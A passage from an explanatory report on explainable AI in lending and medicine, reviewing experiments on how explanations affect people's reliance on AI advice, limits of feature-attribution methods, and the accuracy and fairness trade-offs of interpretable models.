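where a is the share of advice that is correct, c is the share of correct advice that people accept, and r is the share of wrong advice that they reject. When a is 0.8, a one-point rise in c makes up for a four-point fall in r. This changes if the network gets worse. If a recession reduced a to 0.5 and the officers kept their habits, those with explanations would be right 52.5% of the time and those without 62.5%. A lender keeps officers in the process largely for times like these, so r is more important than its weight in the average suggests.

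Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies since 2018 that met their criteria and measured appropriate reliance objectively. By their count, explanations and other common interventions improved it in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Nearly all the studies used novices.

### What the meta-analyses found

Many more experiments have measured accuracy alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which separate groups of people did classification tasks with different kinds of help. It combined results from different tasks using the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals.

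In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. That figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanations. To isolate the effect of explanations, studies compared people who got explained advice with people who got the same kind of advice unexplained. Across 7,706 participants, the difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. That is about one percentage point of accuracy if the standard deviation is 11.5 percentage points, as it was in an experiment on used cars described below.

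Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or from dropping participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk and 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Lists of influential inputs had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The result for counterfactuals is not a reason to withhold one from a refused borrower, who wants to know what to contest and isn't trying to classify anything.

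The results are also more consistent than the literature's reputation for contradiction suggests. Five results accounted for most of the variation in the comparison with unexplained advice. When Haag removed them, the average barely changed and the remaining results agreed fairly well. Explanations seem to improve accuracy a little in many settings and a lot in a few.

An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), set a higher standard by comparing people and AI together with whichever of them did better alone. Across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, the combination did worse on average, by 0.23 on a similar standardised scale, although it did better than people alone by 0.64. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

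The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments that used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for several tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

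Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. This is a guess, but it would account for how little explanations add. A loan officer who can't tell good borrowers from bad ones probably can't judge a reason for refusing a loan either.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback.

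Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results to take this into account. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the combination did 0.30 better, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

It makes sense that explanations and feedback would work together. An explanation might show a loan officer that the network gives a lot of weight to a recent change of job. She can learn that this tends to go with mistakes only if she finds out what happened to the loans. But the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, compared with 148 without feedback. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways.

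Feedback is also hard to get in lending, where an officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. The lender could train her on old loans with known outcomes, but these would cover only approved applicants.

### Experiments that measured both halves

Some of the best results for explanations come from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from the AI. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marked where the AI had detected possible defects.

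The heatmaps helped workers judge when to trust the AI. Workers who had them accepted 98.6% of correct predictions, compared with 93.5% for the others, and overruled 96.9% of wrong ones, compared with 86.4%. They took no longer, at about five seconds an image, and nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI alone. The study's main weakness is that the AI made few mistakes. Its reported scores imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, so the figures for wrong predictions depend heavily on those five.

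Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised accuracy, averaged over X-rays with and without lesions, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with and without heatmaps both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. Those with heatmaps accepted more of the correct predictions (82.1% instead of 72.4%) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). The drop in overruled predictions may be due to chance, since it again rests on about five images and they report no significance test for it.

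*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Participants looked at photographs and specifications from German listings and judged whether each asking price was reasonable. A language model, GPT-5.1, advised them. The researchers chose the listings so that this advice was right exactly 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts.

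When participants also saw a written explanation, they accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, up from 69.9% without one. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points because they accepted more advice and most of it was correct. Accepting more advice helped because even the advice they overrode was correct about two-thirds of the time. But the explanations showed no sign of helping them tell which advice to override.

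Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications, alongside its overall advice. This also raised acceptance of correct advice, from 69.8% to 74.7%, but it cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when the two conclusions agreed, although the study was designed so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not they did. Even participants who saw both the separate conclusions and the explanations were right only 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

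Medicine is a harder test because the model's errors there can be systematic. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 457 clinicians in 13 US states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them.

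The clinicians also saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference could be chance. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit from the heatmaps, but they clearly did not undo most of the damage.

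The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap clearly highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

In the covid studies, researchers used explanation methods to find similar shortcuts. They were looking for faults in the models, whereas a clinician is trying to diagnose one patient. If a heatmap highlights the collarbone, the clinician may not know whether the model is faulty or heatmaps just look that way. Regulators who want explanations to catch a model's errors would do better to require developers and auditors to study the explanations before release than to rely on each doctor to notice the errors.

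Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans without AI, then with AI predictions, and then with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

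### When checking is cheaper than starting again

The main account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it makes checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch. Suppose a program reports that a long loan contract contains a penalty for early repayment. If the program gives the clause number, the reader can confirm this in seconds. If the program instead reports no such penalty, no explanation will help much, because the reader would still have to read the whole contract to check.

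People also have the option of not checking at all. Imagine a loan officer who needs 20 minutes to assess an application from scratch. The network's advice is wrong 10% of the time, and each mistake costs her 40 minutes of extra work later. Accepting the advice unread therefore costs her an average of

0.10 × 40 = 4 minutes.

If the explanation is that the applicant missed four payments last spring, and the file lists them, the reviewer can check it in a minute, so checking is worth doing. If it is a chart of how 60 facts affected the score, she might need 15 minutes to understand it. That is less time than assessing the application from scratch, but more than the four minutes it would take to accept the advice, so she will probably glance at the chart and accept. An explanation therefore has to make checking the advice quicker than accepting it, as well as quicker than redoing the work.

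By the same arithmetic, people will probably check less as systems improve. If the advice were wrong only 1% of the time, accepting it unchecked would lose her 24 seconds on average, so she would not spend even a minute checking. That is reasonable if she has estimated the losses correctly, but an applicant she wrongly refuses may lose far more than 40 minutes. A lender that wants her to check has to make mistakes matter more to her or make checking very quick.

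In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) cite earlier reviews which found that people are more likely to trust an automated system unduly when it is harder to verify that the system is working properly, and that high accuracy can also make them less critical. Their own review of 35 studies concludes that explanations often make a system more acceptable without improving decisions. Very technical or very simple explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Mishra and colleagues also cite research in which people's ability to independently verify a claim predicted their reliance better than whether they received an explanation.

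The factory experiment fits the account best. A heatmap marked one spot on the board, and the worker could compare that spot with a picture of a faultless board. People recruited online also improved when Senoner and colleagues gave them the same task, so expertise was not essential. A radiologist can look at the spot a heatmap marks just as quickly, but still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion, which is the hard part of the job.

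The explanations in the used-car experiment were arguments for the model's verdict. A buyer who read that the mileage was low for the price could confirm the mileage, but to check that the price was fair, the buyer would also need to know what similar cars sell for, which is most of the original task.

The clinicians' failure with the biased models fits this account less well. Checking the model's reasoning should have been easy, since it takes only a moment to see that a heatmap has highlighted bone and not lung, but this wouldn't have told the clinicians the diagnosis. An 80-year-old may well have pneumonia even if the model predicted it for a bad reason, and a clinician who rejected the model's reasoning still had to work out the answer alone. The account therefore needs to be about the effort of checking the answer, which can remain high even when a flaw in the reasoning is obvious.

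### Evidence to check against

If the effort of checking is what matters, a system might do better to provide evidence than to explain its reasoning. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to each assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. One claim was that a windmill can never produce as much energy as went into building it. Participants saw each verdict and how certain the system was, and could open two documents on which it had based the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

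One group received the system's verdict with an explanation of it, a second received the verdict with an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, and a third received only the verdict. People used the verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell correct verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used the verdict.

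Participants reported using the documents more than any other source, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. People who saw no explanations opened all the documents more often than people who did, so explanations seem to have replaced some reading of the evidence. That saves time when the explanation is accurate, but it is risky when the same model has produced both a wrong verdict and the reasons for it. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less, though these correlations were weak.

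Warren and colleagues' experiment showed that people will read evidence if it is close at hand. In earlier studies, most people did not click links to outside sources. Because all participants had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved people's judgement.

In pilot sessions, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Apparently, the original question was so easy to answer from two documents that people had little use for the AI's verdict, let alone an explanation of it.

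Explanations can also help in a way that doesn't involve checking individual answers. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments, one in which 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and one in which 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether loans would be repaid. For each case, participants chose whether to make the prediction themselves or hand it to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction. Some had first studied charts and examples of how the AI generally weighed different facts.

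These participants judged their own abilities more accurately, handed over more cases and made better choices about which ones to hand over. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. For example, a loan officer may start to doubt her judgement of new customers when she sees that the network gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new customer, a factor she has always ignored. She has no individual answer to check, so the effort of checking can't explain the benefit.

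This limits the account, as does the way people have applied it. None of the experiments on advice described here set out to vary how much effort checking took, and it is easy to conclude afterward that an explanation worked because it reduced that effort. A better test would measure how long people need to verify an answer with and without each explanation, then use those times to predict which explanations will help.

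### Over-reliance and the case for ambiguity

The design researchers Sivertsen and colleagues conjectured that explanations might worsen over-reliance and that ambiguity might counter it. Researchers have tested the first idea many times and found some support for it, but not as a general rule.

Explanations tend to make people accept more advice, as they did among the factory workers, radiologists and car buyers when the advice was correct. Mishra and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance compared with showing a prediction alone. But acceptance of wrong advice fell from 13.6% to 3.1% among the factory workers. It rose from 42.3% to 49.2% among the radiologists, though no statistical test was reported, and changed little among the car buyers. In the fact-checking experiment, explanations had no significant effect on reliance. An explanation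 seems more likely to deepen over-reliance when people find it convincing but can't use it to check the answer.

None of these experiments tested the claim that ambiguity protects people, because none gave people deliberately ambiguous advice and counted how much of the wrong advice they rejected. The small study in which designers received ideas as broken text or metaphors did not test it either, because design ideas have no single right answer.

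In the fact-checking experiment, people who read explanations of the system's uncertainty relied on 32.1% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 35.5% for people who saw no explanations, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The explanations stated the uncertainty explicitly, which is different from leaving the system's meaning open to interpretation, and some readers found them contradictory or confusing.

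Some car buyers saw conflicting verdicts, such as when the photographs suggested that a car was overpriced and the specifications suggested that it was not. The conflict gave them a good reason to look again, but seeing it did not change their decisions. This counts somewhat against the conjecture, although the screen still showed one overall recommendation, so the buyers could ignore the conflict.

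The view that people over-rely on advice when checking it takes too much effort suggests that ambiguity would often fail to help. An officer who receives an ambiguous score has to decide what it means before she can check it, which makes checking harder. She may then ignore the score and assess the application herself. That would end her over-reliance, but she would also lose the correct advice, and the lender could get the same result by switching the network off. Or she may choose whichever meaning agrees with what she already thought, and feel more confident for no good reason. Ambiguity would improve her judgement only if it led her to reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting just as much of the correct advice.

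Cognitive forcing is a more direct way to make people think before they accept an answer. As Warren and colleagues describe it, people have to commit to their own answer before they see the system's. According to Mishra and colleagues, such techniques have reduced over-reliance but required more effort. An officer who has already written down "approve" has to confront the network's "refuse", even when the network's advice is perfectly clear.

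## What explainability costs in accuracy

Most of the experiments found that explanations improve people's decisions only slightly, so a lender might reasonably refuse to provide them if doing so greatly reduced accuracy. The loss depends on how the lender makes its system explainable. It can keep its neural network and add post hoc explanations without losing accuracy, but those explanations may misrepresent how the network reached its decisions. Replacing the network with an interpretable model avoids this problem but may make the predictions less accurate.

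### Dividing the credit for an output

A feature-attribution method scores how much each input, or feature, contributed to an output. SHAP calculates these scores using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a network uses only income and debts to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying. It gives one applicant 84%, and the lender wants to explain why this is lower than the 96% it gives a typical applicant. A program runs the network on every combination of her figures and the typical applicant's.

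| Income | Debts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 96% |
| Hers | Typical | 94% |
| Typical | Hers | 92% |
| Hers | Hers | 84% |

The program then turns the typical applicant into her, one fact at a time. If it changes income first, income lowers the estimate by 2 points and debts lower it by another 10. If it changes debts first, debts lower it by 4 points and income by 8. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

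income: −(2 + 8) / 2 = −5

debts: −(4 + 10) / 2 = −7

The two add up to −12, the whole gap between 96% and 84%. 400 facts give too many combinations to run, so real programs approximate the average.

The arithmetic is correct, but the applicant probably wants to know how much a higher income would raise her estimate, and that isn't 5 points whether she keeps her debts or pays them down first. If she raised her income to the typical level and kept her debts, her estimate would rise by 8 points. If she had already paid her debts down to the typical level, the same raise would add only 2.

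Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that attributions can mislead much more badly than this. Their results cover methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the average output for some comparison group, as −5 and −7 did above. With a linear method, when a model adds up separate effects for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method.

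Suppose a network treats savings separately from everything else. The applicant has $2,000. Half of the comparison group have no savings, and the other half have $10,000. Here are the estimates that three different networks would give someone with her other details:

| Network | No savings | $2,000 | $10,000 | Attribution to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards savings | 90% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
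| Ignores savings | 93% | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| Penalises savings | 96% | 93% | 90% | 0 |

In every row, her estimate and the group's average are both 93%, so the attribution is zero. An applicant who learns that savings contributed nothing can't tell whether saving more would help, hurt or make no difference.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this happens in general. For any way a network might behave near the applicant, and any attribution one cares to name, some network has both. It follows that nobody can reliably use the attribution to work out the behaviour. Suppose an adviser looks at attributions to decide whether a higher income would raise an applicant's estimate. Let s be the adviser's chance of correctly answering yes, and t the chance of correctly answering no, each for whichever network makes it lowest. Then

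s + t ≤ 1,

which is no better than tossing a coin, since a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5.

The theorem requires that the networks under consideration include some with fairly flexible shapes, and that the comparison group include people unlike the applicant. Both are usually true. But the theorem concerns the worst case, which might not arise in the networks lenders train. To test attributions in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Methods that examine the network only near the case in question could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as chance.

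People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain entry requirements for clinical trials had no effect on the survival results.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out, as the lender did to get its counterfactual explanation. The theorems are therefore a reason not to summarise a network's behaviour in one number per feature, but they don't rule out explaining a black box after it has been trained.

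### Rudin's dilemma and "fool's gold"

The best-known attack on post hoc explanation is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). She argues that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, a lender could use the explanation as the model and discard the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten. If nobody knows which applicants those are, no applicant can trust the explanation they get, and Rudin concludes that they can't trust the black box either.

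An explanation that always matches a model's output can still give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its outputs, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula can use race to imitate a score that doesn't use race. Rudin would call such formulas summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

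The lawyers Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, illustrate the problem with made-up data for 150 applicants to an imaginary law school. Each applicant has an average university grade out of 4 and a score of up to 180 on the law school admission test. A linear model misclassified nine applicants and a small neural network misclassified six. Babic and Cohen then approximated the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection with a straight line, much as the popular method LIME does for each case.

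For applicants near the average, the line and the curve almost coincide. But for someone with a test score of 175, the grade average required is about 3.0 according to the line and 3.4 according to the network. If she relies on the explanation, she will aim too low and the school will reject her again. The school could draw a new line for each applicant, but then two applicants might find that their explanations contradict each other.

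Babic and Cohen compare these methods to a court clerk who doesn't know why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school diploma in prison, and gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted the cases just as well. Babic and Cohen call this kind of explanation "fool's gold" because it looks like the judge's reason but may have nothing to do with it.

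These criticisms are right about explanations that imitate a black box, but Rudin's dilemma proves less than she suggests. An explanation can be partial without being wrong. For example, "With a grade average of 3.4 you would have got in" is true of the network, even though it could not replace the network. It is also doubtful that distrusting the explanation should lead us to distrust the black box, because a hospital may have good trial evidence for a screening system even if the program that explains its outputs is useless.

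Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that some methods examine a network's internal workings instead of imitating its outputs. Researchers can test whether these methods are faithful, and in one test of heatmaps, some passed and others failed. Crook and colleagues also point out that an incomplete explanation may be enough for an engineer to find a fault, for instance if a heatmap shows that a network is relying on something irrelevant.

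It also matters what a person needs from an explanation. Babic and Cohen insisted on the actual reasons for a decision because only those tell a rejected applicant what to change. Their later paper with Savulescu put justification first, but the kidney patient in its example can do little to improve his place in the queue, so it makes sense that he would care more about whether that place is fair.

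### How often a simple model does as well

Interpretable models, which people can read, are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't be more accurate on a given task than the best model overall. Rudin accepts that they can be less accurate, but says it is a myth that they must be. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or number of late payments, she finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well.

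Her main example is a list of three rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. On the Broward data, the list's false positive and false negative rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

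COMPAS uses more than 130 facts. If the people who fill in the forms get 1% of entries wrong, the chance that a form with 130 entries has no mistakes is

0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.27,

so almost three-quarters of prisoners would have at least one error on their form. A prisoner could check the three facts in the rule list in a minute.

The comparison with COMPAS shows that the courts gain no accuracy by using a secret score, but it is a weak test of whether complexity improves accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. A large neural network would be a better test. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

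In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black-box model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well on FICO's data as black boxes with explanations.

An interpretable model can also help its developers make the next version more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made larger improvements by reading the models, which helped them find and correct problems in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen. A benchmark that tests every method on the same finished data can't measure this benefit.

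### Rashomon sets

Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models is that many problems have a large number of good solutions. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f, meaning some measure of its average error on the training data, and let L* be the lowest loss that any model under consideration achieves. The Rashomon set contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L* + ε,

where ε is a small margin that the developer chooses. If the best model misclassifies 10% of past loans and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies 11% or fewer. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which several people give different accounts of the same killing.

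The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models under consideration that belong to the set. To see why a large ratio helps, imagine that 5,000 of the models are simple enough to read and that they are scattered at random among the rest. If the ratio is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

If the ratio is one in a million, the chance is only about 0.005.

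The argument is weakest where it treats simple models as a random sample, which they aren't really. Crook and colleagues object that Rudin has shown neither that Rashomon sets are usually large nor that large ones contain simple models in every field. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that where the Rashomon set was large, most machine-learning methods tended to perform similarly, and accurate simple models existed. A developer can therefore run several standard methods and, if they all get about the same score, take that as some evidence that an accurate simple model exists and look for one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends the same rule of thumb.

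Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisy data help explain why large Rashomon ratios are common in lending, criminal justice and healthcare. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends partly on illnesses and job losses that a lender can't predict from an application form. A very flexible model will fit some of this noise and then do badly on new cases, so developers who test their models properly choose from simpler kinds. A larger share of those simpler models are about as good as the best one, which means the Rashomon ratio is larger. On this account, a lender loses little accuracy by using a points score, because much of what a more complex model could add would be noise.

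Large Rashomon sets also create problems for post hoc explanations. Suppose income and monthly spending are correlated among loan applicants. One training run may produce a network that relies mostly on income, and the next an equally accurate one that relies mostly on spending. A faithful ranking of the two features would have to change between the two runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

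### Benchmarks on tabular data

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data (data arranged like a spreadsheet), but they also show when she is wrong. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models, which give each input variable its own curve and add up the results, as competitive with neural networks on such data, especially when the dataset is small. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, so they are usually the black boxes to compare against.

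*XNNTab* (2025) tested an interpretable neural network on six datasets against XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The network matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on the other four.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several interpretable models of increasing complexity. On two of the datasets, the results were very different:

| Model | Error in predicting bicycle rentals | Score for detecting diabetes |
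|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| Additive, one curve per fact | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| Sum of 15 simple terms, each using up to two facts | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| Additive, with unrestricted terms for pairs of facts | 49.4 | 0.831 |

The diabetes score is the chance that a model ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without it. The score hardly varies across the models in the table, so someone who wants a readable model can use the linear one with almost no loss of accuracy. On bicycle rentals, the linear model's error is nearly three times that of the most complex model.

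Koike suggests that the difference comes from interactions between facts. For example, many people might rent bicycles at eight in the morning to get to work, but only on working days. A model that adds a fixed amount for the hour and another for the day will predict too many rentals early on Sundays. A lender can look for interactions like this before deciding how simple its model can be.

Koike's comparison shows a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability even among models that are supposed to avoid one. The most accurate are additive models with pairs, in which each term is a picture of how two facts affect the prediction. Koike argues that these pictures are often too irregular for an expert to check against what is known about the subject, though developers often present such models as easy to read. Koike's own model, with 15 smooth terms, is easier to check, but its error on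 rentals is a third higher.

### Images and language

The columns in a lender's table mean something because people designed them, whereas a pixel means almost nothing by itself. To build a readable model that recognises dogs, someone would have to define features such as ears and fur by the brightness of thousands of pixels. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers tried for decades to hand-code features for images and language, and that neural networks did far better once they could learn their own. People can easily recognise a dog or a well-formed sentence, but they can't explain how they do it precisely enough for a computer. There may also be too many useful features to write down.

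Noise is also less of a problem in these fields, since two identical photographs show the same animal. A model can therefore keep finding real patterns at levels of complexity where a loan model would be fitting noise.

Rudin thinks interpretable models are possible for images too. She describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The similarities determine the answer, so the comparison accurately explains how the network reached it. Such networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a birdwatcher can see that it matched one throat to another without knowing whether it responded to the colour, the texture or the lighting. The explanation is useful but less complete than a points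 score.

### A provable cost in clustering

For some problems, mathematicians can calculate the most accuracy that an algorithm could lose by being explainable. Clustering algorithms sort items, such as customers, into groups of similar ones. In the version called k-medians, the algorithm chooses k centres, assigns each customer to the nearest one, and tries to minimise the total distance between customers and their centres. The distance between two customers is the sum of the differences in their income, debts and so on.

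The best groups can be hard to describe, because the boundaries between them may depend on every fact at once. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) proposed requiring that a small decision tree define the groups. Each branch tests a single fact, such as whether income is above $40,000, and each group has exactly one end point. The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio of the total distance for the best tree to the total distance for the best unrestricted grouping.

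Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that this price is at most 1 + H(k−1), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For five groups,

1 + H(4) = 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 3.08.

A bank that sorts its customers into five groups can always find a tree whose total distance is at most about 3.08 times the best possible.

The number comes from a method that starts with a good grouping and makes random cuts, each on a single fact, until every centre is on its own. Consider a customer who is 1 unit from her own centre. The other four centres are a very long distance D away, and each differs from her in a different fact. A random cut is unlikely to fall in the short gap between her and her centre. The chance is about 1/(4D) while all four distant centres remain, 1/(3D) when three remain, and so on. But if it happens, she ends up with a centre D away.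 Her expected extra distance is therefore about

D × (1/(4D) + 1/(3D) + 1/(2D) + 1/D) = 25/12 ≈ 2.08,

which, added to her original 1 unit, gives 3.08. Gupta and colleagues proved that no arrangement of customers and centres is worse than this for the random method.

A cleverer method could avoid the bad cut in this example, but no method avoids a loss of accuracy in every case. Gupta and colleagues also constructed cases in which, when k is large, every possible tree gives a total distance from points to their cluster centres about ln k times that of the best grouping. If the algorithm minimises squared distances instead, as the more common k-means does, the worst-case ratio is much larger and grows at least in proportion to k.

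These figures are limits rather than forecasts, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical datasets often allow good trees. A marketing department might accept groups that are 10% looser if its staff can describe them. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that explainability can reduce accuracy even with perfect data and unlimited computing time, so better algorithms won't always remove the loss.

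### When a simple rule is also less fair

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that simplifying a rule can make it both less efficient and less fair, even though people often want interpretable models because they expect them to be fairer. In the paper's model, an institution accepts a fixed share of applicants, some of whom belong to a disadvantaged group. Efficiency is the average quality of the people accepted, and fairness is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. Membership itself has no effect on how well an applicant will do, but members are less likely to have the qualities that predict success. A simple rule groups together applicants who differ in some of these qualities and gives them all the group's average score.

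Suppose a points score treats all seasonal workers alike, although those with a good payment record repay 96% of the time and those with a poor one 86%. There are 100 seasonal workers, 50 from an advantaged group and 50 from a disadvantaged group. Thirty in the advantaged group and 20 in the disadvantaged group have good records. The lender can make 20 more loans.

| How the lender chooses | Expected repayment | Loans to disadvantaged group |
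|---|---|---|
| Simple score, then by lot | 91% | 10 |
| Simple score, then by group average | 92% | 0 |
| Good payment record, then by lot | 96% | 8 |
| Good payment record, disadvantaged group first | 96% | 20 |

The first row shows the simple rule, and the last shows a rule that is better in both respects. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if a simple rule groups together people of different quality, some more complex rule always improves on it in both respects, at least for some numbers of acceptances.

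Their other result, shown by the change from the first row to the second, is that ignoring payment records gives the lender an incentive to discriminate that it would not have if it used them. Membership of the disadvantaged group becomes a clue to what the records contain, so the lender can raise its repayment rate by discriminating. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to "ban the box" laws, which stop employers asking job applicants about criminal records. A field experiment found that racial gaps in callbacks grew where these laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess the missing information.

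The effect on fairness depends on how the institution uses the extra information. In the third row, the lender uses payment records without regard to group, and the disadvantaged group gets fewer loans than under the simple rule. To improve both measures in this example, the lender has to favour the group's members among applicants with equally good records, which American credit law generally forbids. The more robust conclusion is that the simple rule, however readable, gives careful seasonal workers from the disadvantaged group no chance to show that they are careful.

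This doesn't contradict the argument from Rashomon sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that the institution could know each applicant's true quality, while Rudin considers models that must learn from limited, noisy data. If a lender has made only a dozen past loans to seasonal workers with good records, its estimate for them might be less accurate than the average for all seasonal workers. If it has made thousands, grouping these workers with the others is a choice that it should be able to defend to the people affected.

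### Language models with most of their weights removed

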